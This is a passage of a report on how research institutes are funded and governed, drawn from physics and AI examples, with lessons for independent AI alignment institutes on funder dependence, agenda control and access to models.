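His complaint about core funding is stronger. In 2021 British universities received about £3 billion a year for specific projects and £2.2 billion in core funding. IRO status let the London Institute compete for project grants but gave it no access to core funding. UKRI normally covers four fifths of a project's cost, so the institute would have to find the rest elsewhere.

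Fink proposed that established IROs should be able to apply for five years of core funding based on a business plan, provided they kept competing for project grants. Canada has since created a fund that works much like this, which provides Perimeter's federal money.

### The London Institute's accounts

The Charity Commission's *Financial history London Institute for Mathematical Sciences* page shows how unsteady the institute's income has been since it became an IRO.

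| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £535,000 | £423,000 |
| 2021 | £671,000 | £831,000 |
| 2022 | £910,000 | £941,000 |
| 2023 | £3.07 million | £1.89 million |
| 2024 | £907,000 | £2.26 million |

The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences received half of its 2024 income from one private donor, the Khodorkovsky Foundation. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists no public body among that year's funders. The institute had applied to UKRI for £3.9 million. The trustees valued those applications at £0.9 million, based on UKRI's success rates, but had no final decisions when they wrote their report in October 2025.

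At the end of 2024 the institute had £40,536 in cash, less than a week's spending. Its debts exceeded its assets by £781,339, and it owed its director £130,515 in salary that had built up since 2020. It recovered by securing nearly £6 million in the first eight months of 2025, some of it spread over five years. But an institute cannot safely plan its payroll around gifts that may arrive a few months late.

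The institute also struggled to find money for senior staff and rent, because donors often paid for particular scientists or programmes. The Khodorkovsky Foundation's recent gifts were more generous, covering the scientists' salaries plus an equal amount for space, support and communication. Few public funders pay overheads that high.

The institute's income had fallen below the limit for a compulsory audit, so an independent examiner checked the 2024 accounts instead. The examination cost £6,000, compared with £12,900 for the previous year's audit. Forgoing the audit could cost the institute more than it saved if UKRI wants audited accounts at the next reassessment.

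Even audited accounts can mislead a funder. In its 2024 report, the institute corrected its audited figures for 2023, which had included £1.14 million of intangible assets that accounting rules did not allow and £406,183 of tax credits it was not entitled to. A UKRI reviewer who relied on the original figures would have thought the institute much more secure than it was.

The institute has responded by changing its board. Two eminent scientists resigned as trustees in March 2025, and the institute now appoints people who can donate or persuade others to donate. One new trustee co-founded a biotechnology company that invested £2.9 million in the institute between 2020 and 2024. An alignment institute that followed this example could end up with a trustee from an AI company, which would make its independence harder to defend.

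### Perimeter's founding gift

Perimeter, in Waterloo, Ontario, started with far more money. According to the Perimeter Institute, Mike Lazaridis, who founded the company behind the BlackBerry phone, decided in 1999 to give the institute C$100 million, a third of his fortune. Two of his colleagues gave C$10 million each. Lazaridis has now given more than C$150 million in total.

Research Money's *Perimeter Institute donation may pave way for golden era in Canadian philanthropy* (2000) reported that the three men gave company shares, which Perimeter's board could sell at any time. The shares later lost most of their value as other smartphones overtook the BlackBerry. Alignment institutes may soon receive similar gifts of AI company shares. They should insist on the same right to sell, and agree in advance how quickly to sell.

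The Canadian government began to support Perimeter in 2002, after the private gift. Ontario then promised it C$50 million in a provincial budget (Research Money, *Ontario government commits $100 million to Waterloo Institutes*), while Lazaridis and his wife committed a new C$50 million. From 2007 to 2022, each government paid Perimeter C$10 million a year under successive five-year agreements.

### Matched money and a board that decides

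The federal agreement required Perimeter to raise at least one dollar from other sources for every federal dollar. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017) found that Perimeter raised $2.56 per federal dollar. It also found that 53.5% of the institute's funding came from governments and 46.5% from private sources. If these figures cover the same money, the $2.56 includes Ontario's contribution, and private donors gave about $1.65 for each federal dollar.

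Perimeter is a registered charity whose board has the final say on its structure and development. The federal government does not manage or directly oversee it, and the department used only half to three-quarters of one official's time to administer the agreement. An outside committee of scientists reviews the research and reports to the board.

The agreement for 2012 to 2017 set broad aims of strengthening research, training young scientists and improving public education, but did not prescribe research topics. In return, Perimeter accepted substantial work outside research. It spent C$3.2 million of its C$24.9 million budget on outreach in the eight months to March 2025. An alignment institute that wanted a similar agreement might also have to offer courses or public information, which would take some staff time but would not change its research questions.

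### A smaller federal grant at renewal

Perimeter must now compete for its federal money. The government announced the Strategic Science Fund in 2021 for independent, non-profit research and science organisations. The Government of Canada says it invited 35 applicants to submit full proposals in the first competition. Experts assess the proposals, and ministers make the final decision.

The fund supports an organisation for five years. Under the rules set by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the recipient should have an independent chair, and at least a third of its board members should be independent. It normally has to raise matching money from outside the federal government, and it must submit financial reports every quarter and a report and plan every year. Applicants must show that their work serves federal priorities and that federal money plays a critical role in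 it.

In 2024 the Perimeter Institute announced C$34.4 million from the fund over five years and C$36 million from Ontario over three.

| | Yearly payment, 2007–2022 | Yearly average under current agreement | Agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | C$10 million | C$6.9 million | 2029 |
| Ontario | C$10 million | C$12 million | 2027 |

The federal payment fell by 31% before inflation, and Ontario's increase made up about two-thirds of the loss. The different end dates also help, because Perimeter does not have to renegotiate with both governments in the same year. Perimeter Institute's *Summary of Operating Costs* explains that the institute moved the end of its financial year to March to match the governments' and avoid preparing two sets of reports.

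The fund could suit a Canadian alignment institute because it accepts independent non-profits that NSERC excludes. If the five-year cycle continues, the next large opportunity may come around 2029. A new institute would need matching donors before then and would have to persuade ministers that its research mattered to Canada.

### How much Perimeter needs its governments

According to Perimeter Institute's *Summarized Financial Statements* (2025), government grants made up 61% of its revenue excluding investment income in the eight months to March 2025, and 27% with investment income included. Perimeter held C$469 million in investments, nearly four times the founding gifts, not adjusted for inflation.

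If the institute spent 4% of those investments each year, it would have about C$19 million, roughly half of its usual annual costs. It could survive losing both government grants, though as a much smaller institute. But the investments could also make the federal grant harder to renew, because a minister may reasonably ask why an institute with so much money needs it.

### What the official evaluations found

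The 2017 evaluation was very favourable and made no recommendations, but its evidence on management was thin. The evaluators interviewed seven people, five who worked for Perimeter or sat on its board and two who worked in the department that funded it. For research quality they relied on an earlier outside review that Perimeter had commissioned under its funding agreement.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021) offers better evidence. The evaluators found that 4.7% of Perimeter's papers were among the most cited 1% worldwide, compared with 2.2% of all Canadian papers in physics and space science. Citations are an imperfect measure, and an institute that recruits excellent physicists would be likely to score well however it was funded. The evaluators also warned that they could not easily attribute particular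 results to federal funding, and that many interviewees were beneficiaries.

They also found that the federal money let Perimeter change its research agenda quickly. Ordinary grants would not have allowed this. Perimeter's researchers won C$2 million in NSERC Discovery Grants between 2015 and 2019, but the money went to the universities where they also held posts. The grant holders could not use it to pay postdoctoral researchers, who made up 60% of Perimeter's resident research community.

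The evaluators recommended that the department and Perimeter develop ways to measure the institute's effects on experiments and private companies. These measures would add only a little to Perimeter's reports, but they could matter if the government later used them to decide whether to renew its funding. An alignment institute should try to agree with its funder at the start on what counts as success, because a funder that wants commercial results may undervalue a method that prevents an accident.

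### Public support in France and Germany

The Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), near Paris, is a private foundation. The businessman Léon Motchane founded it in 1958 with support from industry, and the French state later became a major supporter. The institute has a small permanent faculty and many more visitors. Its professors choose their own problems and do not have to teach.

Alexander Grothendieck, one of the most influential mathematicians of the twentieth century, left the institute in 1970 after learning that part of its budget came from the French defence ministry. Some alignment researchers might also object to military money, so an institute should consult its staff before it joins a programme such as AI Forge.

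Germany's Max Planck Society gives its scientists more lasting support. The society is a registered association that runs more than 80 institutes, including ones for gravitational physics, quantum optics and astrophysics. The federal and state governments supply most of its budget as core funding, and have agreed to increase that funding by 3% a year until 2030. The society chooses the institutes' directors, who each set the research agenda of a department and hire its staff. Outside scientists review the work every few years.

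The Max Planck Society shows that a government can pay for most of an organisation's work without choosing its research questions. To get the same terms, the founders of a new alignment institute would have to persuade the society to create it or to appoint an alignment researcher as a director. The new institute or department would then belong to the society, which could close a department or change its subject when the director retired.

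### Observatories run by a consortium

Seven universities founded the Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy (AURA), an American non-profit, in 1957. It runs national observatories for NSF and the science centre for the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes for NASA. The government pays for the telescopes, and AURA employs the people who operate them. Alignment institutes could use a similar consortium to manage shared computers.

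AURA has less control over its future than Perimeter, because NSF and NASA decide which facilities to support and can ask other organisations to compete to run them. Astronomers still have considerable freedom, because they propose their own observations and committees of scientists choose among the proposals.

| Institute | Legal form | Public share of income | Funding period | Who chooses the questions |
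|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Institute | Charity, limited by guarantee | No public funder named in 2024 | Grants and gifts, mostly up to five years | Its scientists, in posts that donors often pay for |
| Perimeter | Charity with its own board | 61% before investment income, 27% after | Three years from Ontario, five from the federal government | Its director and scientists, under the board |
| IHES | Private foundation | Roughly half | Regular state grant | Each professor |
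| Max Planck Society | Registered association | Most of it | No fixed end, with increases agreed to 2030 | The directors of its institutes |
| AURA | Non-profit university consortium | Nearly all | Agreements of several years | Astronomers, through competition for telescope time |

### The 2026 cuts to British physics

British particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics depend heavily on one funder, UKRI's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC). Early in 2026, Physics World's *UK physics leaders express ‘deep concern’ over funding cuts* reported that STFC expected to cut spending from its core budget to at least 30% below the 2024/25 level. Inflation, energy prices and exchange rates had added more than £50 million a year to its costs. The heads of physics at 45 universities signed a letter of protest.

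The eventual cut to research in these three fields was much smaller. Their annual budget will fall by £6 million, or 2.7%, by 2030, according to *英国物理学家和天文学家对经费削减感到愤怒* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report. Even so, the UK withdrew about £49 million from an upgrade to LHCb, a CERN experiment that British scientists have long led, and £58.8 million from a planned American collider. LHCb's leaders warned that the experiment might end early, with 80% of its data uncollected.

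In 2028, UKRI will also stop paying £2.8 million a year for e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes. The network is the only source of research funding for the Lovell Telescope at Jodrell Bank. The observatory warned that it might have to close, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026).

A small percentage cut can do this much damage because STFC spends a large part of its budget on international subscriptions and national facilities, which it cannot easily reduce. Most of the rest supports the scientists who use them. STFC said it wanted to concentrate its investment where it would have the greatest long-term effect, and its head, Michele Dougherty, said the cuts protected money for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. That choice is defensible, but it does little for a team whose whole project has lost its funding.

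UKRI's total budget was growing at the time. In *UKRI CEO updates the research community on areas of uncertainty*, Chapman promised that grants for researchers' own ideas would rise from £737 million to £866 million a year by 2029–30, and stressed that the cost pressures were unique to STFC. Over four years UKRI will also spend £1.6 billion on AI and £1 billion on quantum technology. Alignment institutes may benefit from this preference for AI now, but could lose out in the same way if the government's priorities change.

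The Institute of Physics called the cuts "ruinous" (Banks, 2026, *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*). Two Nobel laureates, David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi, joined the protests over LHCb in November (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal*). Days later, physicists and astronomers were still warning of a "spiral of decline" in universities. Even with a well-organised field and famous supporters, physicists had failed to get the decision reversed within four months.

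Perimeter would cope better with a similar decision than the Lovell Telescope, whose operators have about two years to replace all of its research funding. If Perimeter lost its entire federal grant, it would have to find other funding for about a fifth of its annual costs, and it could draw on its investments while it looked.

### Theory is cheap, but access to models is not guaranteed

Theorists need little equipment. The London Institute's accounts for 2024 list £4,158 for software and computer supplies, less than 0.2% of its total costs. Rent was £470,000, and salaries made up most of the rest. At the same cost per employee, a 20-person group working on the mathematics of alignment would need about £2.8 million a year, or more if it had to compete with AI companies on pay. A few donors or one public funder could support such a group for a decade.

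Experimental alignment research costs more and depends more on other organisations. An institute can download openly published models and study their internals on rented computers, but it needs a company's permission to do the same with an unreleased model. Even with enough money for computing, it may be unable to test its methods on the systems that worry it most.

Physicists have dealt with a similar dependence through partnerships. Perimeter's theorists wrote software for a Canadian radio telescope that made one type of search 100 times faster, and they helped analyse the first image of a black hole, without having to build the telescopes. Their partners were scientific collaborations that wanted outside help to interpret their data. An AI company may also want help, but it has a commercial reason to restrict tests that could embarrass it or delay a product.

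Astronomers can apply for time on a national telescope, and other scientists judge their proposals. Alignment researchers have no comparable right to use the largest models, and AI Forge offers access only through university-led teams. A government that wanted to support an experimental alignment institute would therefore need to negotiate access to models as well as pay for staff and computing. The access agreement should last as long as the grant, or the institute could still be paying researchers after they lose the models they need for experiments.

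## How funders shape a research agenda

Funders can usually influence what an institute studies without giving orders. They can advertise money for a subject, pay only when the work reaches agreed milestones, or let a grant lapse. AI companies can also limit what outside researchers see and publish, whether or not they fund the work. The threat of losing a large grant is probably the most powerful of these influences, and the hardest to observe, because an institute may change its plans before anyone makes the threat openly.

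### The subjects of calls

A funder's call on a chosen subject mostly attracts researchers who already work on something similar. Kyle Myers studied this effect in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using data from NIH, which sometimes sets money aside for a specific topic and invites applications. Myers measured how closely each invitation matched scientists' earlier work, then estimated how the match and the money on offer affected their decisions to apply.

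Myers found that larger awards attracted scientists whose previous work was further from the target topic, but NIH had to offer a lot of extra money to get someone to change topic even slightly. Myers also found that targeted calls could still be good value, because more productive scientists competed for them.

This finding only partly applies to institutes. A professor with a permanent post can ignore an unsuitable call for proposals, but an institute that pays 20 people from project grants may have to apply for anything its staff could plausibly do. An institute can also enter a new subject by hiring people who already know it, which may be cheaper than persuading its existing researchers to switch.

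In alignment, funding calls probably have more effect on which institutes grow than on what individual researchers believe is important. If a government funds research on safe robots but not on theories of why models might deceive people, the robotics groups will hire and the theorists will continue with less money.

### Milestones and renewal

The best evidence on research freedom comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds scientists rather than projects. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years, was lenient at the first review, and gradually phased out funding for those it did not renew. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lasted three to five years, paid for a project described in advance, and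 were harder to renew after a failure.

The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the comparison group so that its past record resembled the HHMI group's, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

"Incentives and Creativity" (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) estimated that an appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, its investigators should have had fewer such failures, so the result suggests that they took more risks. Their research also moved further from their earlier subjects.

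However, HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its selectors may have noticed promise that did not show in publication records. An appointment also brought generous funding and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from freedom alone.

HHMI gave this freedom to individual scientists, who stayed at their universities, whereas core funding gives it to an institute's leaders, who may not pass it on to their researchers. An institute whose director assigns everyone to one problem could have complete agenda independence and still get little of the benefit that HHMI's investigators enjoyed. Alignment researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years also have less time for failed experiments than biologists in the 1990s did.

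Even so, the study supports long awards with a forgiving first review rather than the one-year projects typical of public alignment programmes. Payment by milestone, as in X-Labs, can discourage exploration, because a team that follows an unexpected result may be paid later.

### The minister's letter to the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute shows how a government can redirect an institute it does not own. The Turing, founded in 2015, is a charity with its own board, but most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. The government then promised it £100 million of core funding over five years.

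In July 2025, little more than a year into that period, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair. He wanted it to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (AI that the UK controls itself) ahead of its other work. He also suggested new leaders with a relevant background. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle said further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter.

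Kyle confirmed that the institute should still receive the money it needed for its reforms, but said that the government might review its longer-term funding in 2026. He also promised to maintain research funding from defence and security bodies for three years, according to *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025). The institute could therefore be sure of about two years of funding from a five-year award, and its firmest promise of money was for defence.

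The institute agreed within six weeks. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that its leaders told Kyle they would "step up" defence work. They planned to continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's aims and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Money from these other funders gave the institute a reason to keep some of its older subjects, but the choice still depended on what those funders wanted.

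### What the government and its critics argued

Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that because it relied on public funding, it had to provide value for money. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, wanted it to move from a broad portfolio of projects to a more focused model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

The institute also had problems unrelated to defence. An independent review in 2024 found clear value in its work but called its governance a "hindrance", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). At the end of that year, 93 staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leaders. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further than Kyle and wanted the government to dismantle and rebuild the institute, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute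 must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to ministers using defence research as "cover for broader institutional failure", though not to the research itself. He argued that the country needed a body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI. A member of staff called a single focus "too narrow" for a national institute, because AI has uses in so many fields.

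The critics have the better argument on this point. Poor governance was a good reason to change the board or the managers, but it did not show that defence was a better subject than health, and Kyle could have made the two demands separately. He also wanted the institute to depend less on government funding from 2026–27, so he was asking for more influence in return for a smaller share of the budget.

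### What changed at the institute

Some of the cuts that followed Kyle's letter were planned before he wrote it. In April 2025, three months before the letter, the institute's chief scientist said that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* later reported that the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects, slightly fewer than the 82 that the April plan implied. The institute also told about 50 of its more than 400 staff that their jobs were at risk.

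The letter had a clearer effect on what the institute did next. The institute's earlier strategy had covered health, the environment and defence. After the letter, it announced a new mission to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyber-attacks, and asked a former Royal Air Force commodore to advise it on defence and security.

The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September 2025. Kyle left his post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, but the policy continued. In 2026, UKRI reviewed the institute and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports clear evidence of scientific excellence, but judges the institute's value for money and its "strategic alignment" with the government's priorities unsatisfactory.

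The Turing's new chief executive, George Williamson, previously ran a government unit that builds gadgets for the intelligence agencies. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he has made national resilience the institute's main focus. Williamson also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry put on the risk of human extinction from AI. Alignment researchers there would work for a chief executive who is unconvinced by one of the main reasons people enter their field.

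By late November 2026, the Alan Turing Institute was making "positive progress" on value for money, according to a review reported in Times Higher Education (*Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026). That may reassure the government, but it is too early to say whether the institute's change of subject has produced better research.

### Political review of American grants

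The US government is trying to gain a similar influence over individual grants. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It requires agencies to have senior political appointees review discretionary grants, which are grants an agency chooses to make rather than ones Congress has allocated by law. Appointees must check that these grants advance the president's policy priorities. The order also directs the White House budget office (OMB) to make discretionary grants easier to terminate.

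The grant rules that OMB and 41 agencies proposed in May 2026 would write much of this into regulation. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), scientific reviewers could still recommend proposals, but the appointees could not routinely defer to their recommendations. An institute could therefore receive excellent scores from other scientists and still lose the grant because an official thought its subject did not serve the president's aims.

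This need not harm alignment research under the present administration, which supports work on interpretability and AI control through AI Forge. But an institute would have an incentive to describe its research in terms of national security, and eventually to choose projects that fit the description.

### The power to end an award

The proposal would also complete a large expansion of the circumstances in which agencies can end grants. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) traces this expansion since 2013.

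| Version of the rules | When an agency can end a grant without the recipient's consent |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The recipient has broken the grant's terms |
| 2020 and 2024 | Also if the grant no longer serves the programme's goals or the agency's priorities |
| Proposed in 2026 | Also if the agency decides that ending it is in the agency's own interest, including when the grant does not serve the national interest |

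NSF has included the second of these powers in its grant conditions since at least November 2020, so its grantees already face some of this risk. Under the proposed rules, officials would judge priorities and the national interest as they stood on the day of termination. A three-year grant that began in 2027 would still be running in January 2029, when a new president with different priorities might take office.

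Agencies could also suspend a grant for up to 90 days while they decided whether to end it. If they ended it for policy reasons, they would have to give only a brief written summary of why, and would not have to offer a hearing or an appeal. The institute could still sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the proposal, an organisation that passes on federal money could also end a junior partner's share if that served the organisation's own interest. A university could therefore drop an alignment institute from a joint project even if the government was happy with the institute's work. These rules would not automatically apply to X-Labs awards, which are not grants.

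### Whether the American rules are in force

The rules are still a proposal. OMB had intended to complete them by 1 October, but a congressional ban prevents it from doing so until 11 December, or later if Congress extends the ban. Federal News Network (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had not yet decided. The ban applies to the rules, not the executive order, so agencies can continue to use political review in the meantime.

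Opponents threatened in July to sue, and the public submitted almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). A court would normally not hear the case until the rule is final. Grant recipients have already filed many lawsuits over terminations in 2025 that relied on the existing power.

OMB says the changes would improve transparency and accountability and reduce the burden on recipients. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration's Plan To Politicize Federal Grants Would Harm American Health* (2026) that the changes would break the laws on how agencies make rules and violate constitutional rights.

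The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service raises a narrower legal doubt about whether OMB can bind universities and charities. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it give financial direction to the executive branch. The law does not expressly let OMB bind organizations outside the executive branch, and no federal court appears to have decided the question. A successful challenge on this ground might limit OMB's authority but would not necessarily stop each agency from adopting similar conditions itself.

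### Seats on the board

A board seat gives a funder information and a vote. The founders of the Francis Crick Institute nominate half its trustees, and Wellcome's chief executive chairs the board of the Sanger Institute. UKRI's review of the Turing recommended that key stakeholders be represented on its board.

British charity trustees must act in the charity's interests, even if a funder nominated them. A nominated trustee may still find it hard to oppose the funder, and so may other trustees if the funder's next grant will pay half the salaries. An institute can limit this influence by giving independent members a majority and excluding a funder's nominees from decisions about that funder's grants. Kyle's letter shows the limits of such safeguards, because he got most of what he wanted without a vote on the board.

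### Access to models and control of publication

Companies can restrict research by limiting access to their models and data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to examine how fast the company's models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

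Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress could make the world less safe. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outside readers cannot tell which concern justified each one. They can read METR's conclusion but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

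The arrangement was still useful, because METR could not have made the estimate without access, and it could tell readers how important the missing evidence was. An alignment institute that negotiates similar access should ask for a written agreement that lets it tell readers the same, sets a deadline for the company's review, and names an independent person to settle disputes over redactions. It should also have other work to do if the company refuses, or it may have to accept the company's terms.

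Governments can also cut off access to models. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models, according to Stan. A British institute that used those models in its experiments could have lost them even if its funding, board and relationship with Anthropic were secure.

### Private donors

A private donor can drop a subject without explaining the decision to Parliament or Congress. Independent alignment institutes are especially exposed to this because so much of their money comes from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding mathematical approaches to alignment, for example, the remaining funders might not be able to support all the institutes that pursue them.

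Donors can also attach conditions to their gifts. A gift that pays only for interpretability researchers has much the same effect on an institute as a government call for interpretability research. Unrestricted gifts leave the choice to the institute, but its leaders may still avoid subjects they think the donor dislikes. Nobody has measured how often this happens in alignment research, and neither donors nor institutes have much reason to disclose it.

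### Two measures of dependence

An institute can estimate its exposure with two calculations. The first, the Herfindahl index, measures how concentrated its income is. The institute squares each funder's share of its income and adds the results. Economists use the same index to measure competition in a market.

If three funders provide 60%, 25% and 15% of an institute's income, the concentration index is the sum of the squared shares, 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. An institute with a single funder scores 1, and one with ten equal funders scores 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal funders, about 2.2 in this example.

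The calculation should count funders with the same source of money as one. If a single billionaire is the source of both the 60% and the 15% shares, the shares become 75% and 25%, and the index rises to 0.625. The institute then has the equivalent of 1.6 equal funders, even though it has three grant agreements.

For AI safety funding as a whole, the same index falls from about 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026, based on Manifund's figures and counting each funder on its list separately. This is equivalent to going from fewer than two equal funders to about three. Combining funds that share a donor would raise the index in both years.

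The second calculation shows how many months an institute could survive if its largest funder left. It divides the institute's unrestricted reserves by the monthly gap between its costs and its remaining income. Suppose the institute in the example has annual costs and income of £4 million each, and holds £1 million in unrestricted reserves. Losing its largest funder would reduce its income by £2.4 million a year, or £200,000 a month, so its reserves would last five months.

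| Response | Monthly gap | Time until reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| The institute makes no cuts | £200,000 | 5 months |
| It cuts costs by a quarter at once | About £117,000 | About 8½ months |
| It makes no cuts, but the funder pays through six months' notice | Nothing for six months, then £200,000 | 11 months |

This institute should ask for a notice period when it negotiates the grant, because six months' notice is worth £1.2 million to it, more than its entire reserves. A 90-day suspension of the same funder's payments, like those US agencies may soon be able to order, would cost it about £600,000.

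An institute needs both figures because either can mislead on its own. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences got half its 2024 income from one donor, so it could not have scored higher than 0.5. That is only slightly worse than the score in the example, but the institute had almost run out of cash. The Perimeter Institute relies heavily on two governments for its grants, but could operate on its investments for years. The two figures show how much refusing a funder's interference would hurt an institute financially, but not whether the funder interferes.

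### Public accountability and its limits

The UK government replied to critics of the Alan Turing Institute that an institute so reliant on public money should expect the government to have some say in its future. In May 2025, a minister similarly argued in the House of Lords that government funding brings a responsibility to ensure that the institute is run well (quoted in Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*).

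This is a good argument for checking an institute's accounts, governance and scientific quality. It also justifies giving the government some say over what the institute studies. Voters elect governments partly to decide how to spend public money, and a government that wants research on protecting power stations from cyber-attacks can reasonably pay for it. A government has a stronger claim to direct research at a national institute it helped to create than at a private charity that has won one public grant. Private donors who direct research have no comparable mandate from the public.

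The argument is weaker when a funder wants to change an institute's subject partway through an award. By then the institute has hired people and signed agreements based on the original terms, and its researchers may need years to produce results. A government can keep control of public spending by agreeing a broad purpose at the start, publishing the criteria for renewal and changing the purpose only when the award ends. Germany's federal and state governments already give the Max Planck Society more freedom than this by letting its scientists choose their own questions.

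Governments should be most cautious about steering an institute that assesses their own policies or the AI systems they use. Suppose an alignment institute finds that a model is unsafe for military planning just as the defence ministry is about to buy it. If the same ministry provides 60% of the institute's income and can end the grant to serve its own interests, the institute has a strong reason to delay or soften its findings. Taxpayers would be paying for advice they could not fully trust. It would be better for a different public body to fund the institute, under an agreement that let the institute publish without the ministry's approval.

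## Institutional forms compared for an institute that grows

The legal form of an alignment group largely determines who can stop its research. A university can freeze a centre's hiring, a minister can rewrite a government laboratory's remit, and shareholders can replace a company's directors. A standalone charity answers only to its own board, but it has no parent organisation whose track record, finance office or cash it can rely on.

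| Form | Who signs the grant | Who employs the staff | Who can veto the agenda | First public money | What limits growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | The university | The university | The faculty or department | At once | Posts, pay scales and the host's goodwill |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor's board | At once, if the sponsor is eligible | The sponsor's fee and appetite for risk |
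| Standalone charity | The charity | The charity | Its own board | Under a year in the US or EU; about four years for an ordinary UKRI grant | Core funding and reserves |
| Company or public benefit corporation | The company | The company | Directors and, through them, shareholders | Quickly by contract; few grants | Customers and investors |
| Government laboratory | Usually nobody, as ministers set a budget | The state | Ministers | At once | Public budgets and pay |
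| Facility run by a university consortium | The consortium's non-profit | The non-profit | Member universities and the agency that pays | After the members agree and an agency selects them | The agency's budget |
| Umbrella body for small groups | The umbrella | Usually the umbrella | The umbrella's board | As for a charity at first; at once for groups that join later | Shared liability and limits on bids per organisation |

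### University centres and the closure of FHI

A new university centre can apply for public money in its first week, because its host university is already eligible and has audited accounts and a research office. But the host controls whether the centre can use the money it raises.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's future, including AI. Its funders included Elon Musk and the European Research Council, according to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, according to the closing statement on the institute's website. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

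Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, blamed "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" for its closure in a final report quoted in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. He warned in the report's abstract, which appears in Pablo (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that the report was neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford's statement, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, thanked the researchers but gave no reason for the closure, so outsiders have a detailed explanation only from the institute's side.

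Whatever the faculty's reasons, a hiring freeze can shrink a centre without anyone formally closing it. If 15% of the staff leave each year and the centre cannot replace them, it loses almost 40% of its people in three years. New donors cannot help if the faculty won't let the centre approach them.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and relaunched as a non-profit before FHI closed. It kept its mission and most of its research, and said the new structure gave it more flexibility to train and support other researchers.

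Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is a university centre, as FHI was. Its academics can lead proposals to AI Forge, which Redwood Research cannot do. A centre like this can do well under a supportive department, but its founders should agree in writing who can freeze hiring and for how long, and whether the group may take its grants elsewhere.

### Fiscal sponsors and umbrella bodies

A fiscal sponsor usually takes a percentage of a group's income and carries the legal risk, so it can refuse a contract or a project it considers too dangerous. These terms are reasonable for a team of five that wants to start work at once. A team of 50 might be larger than the sponsor's own staff, and a serious mistake could ruin both the team and the sponsor.

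METR started in a similar way, as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit. In December 2023 METR announced that it would leave incubation and become a standalone non-profit. It became independent after building a team and a reputation, much as the Broad Institute did on a larger scale.

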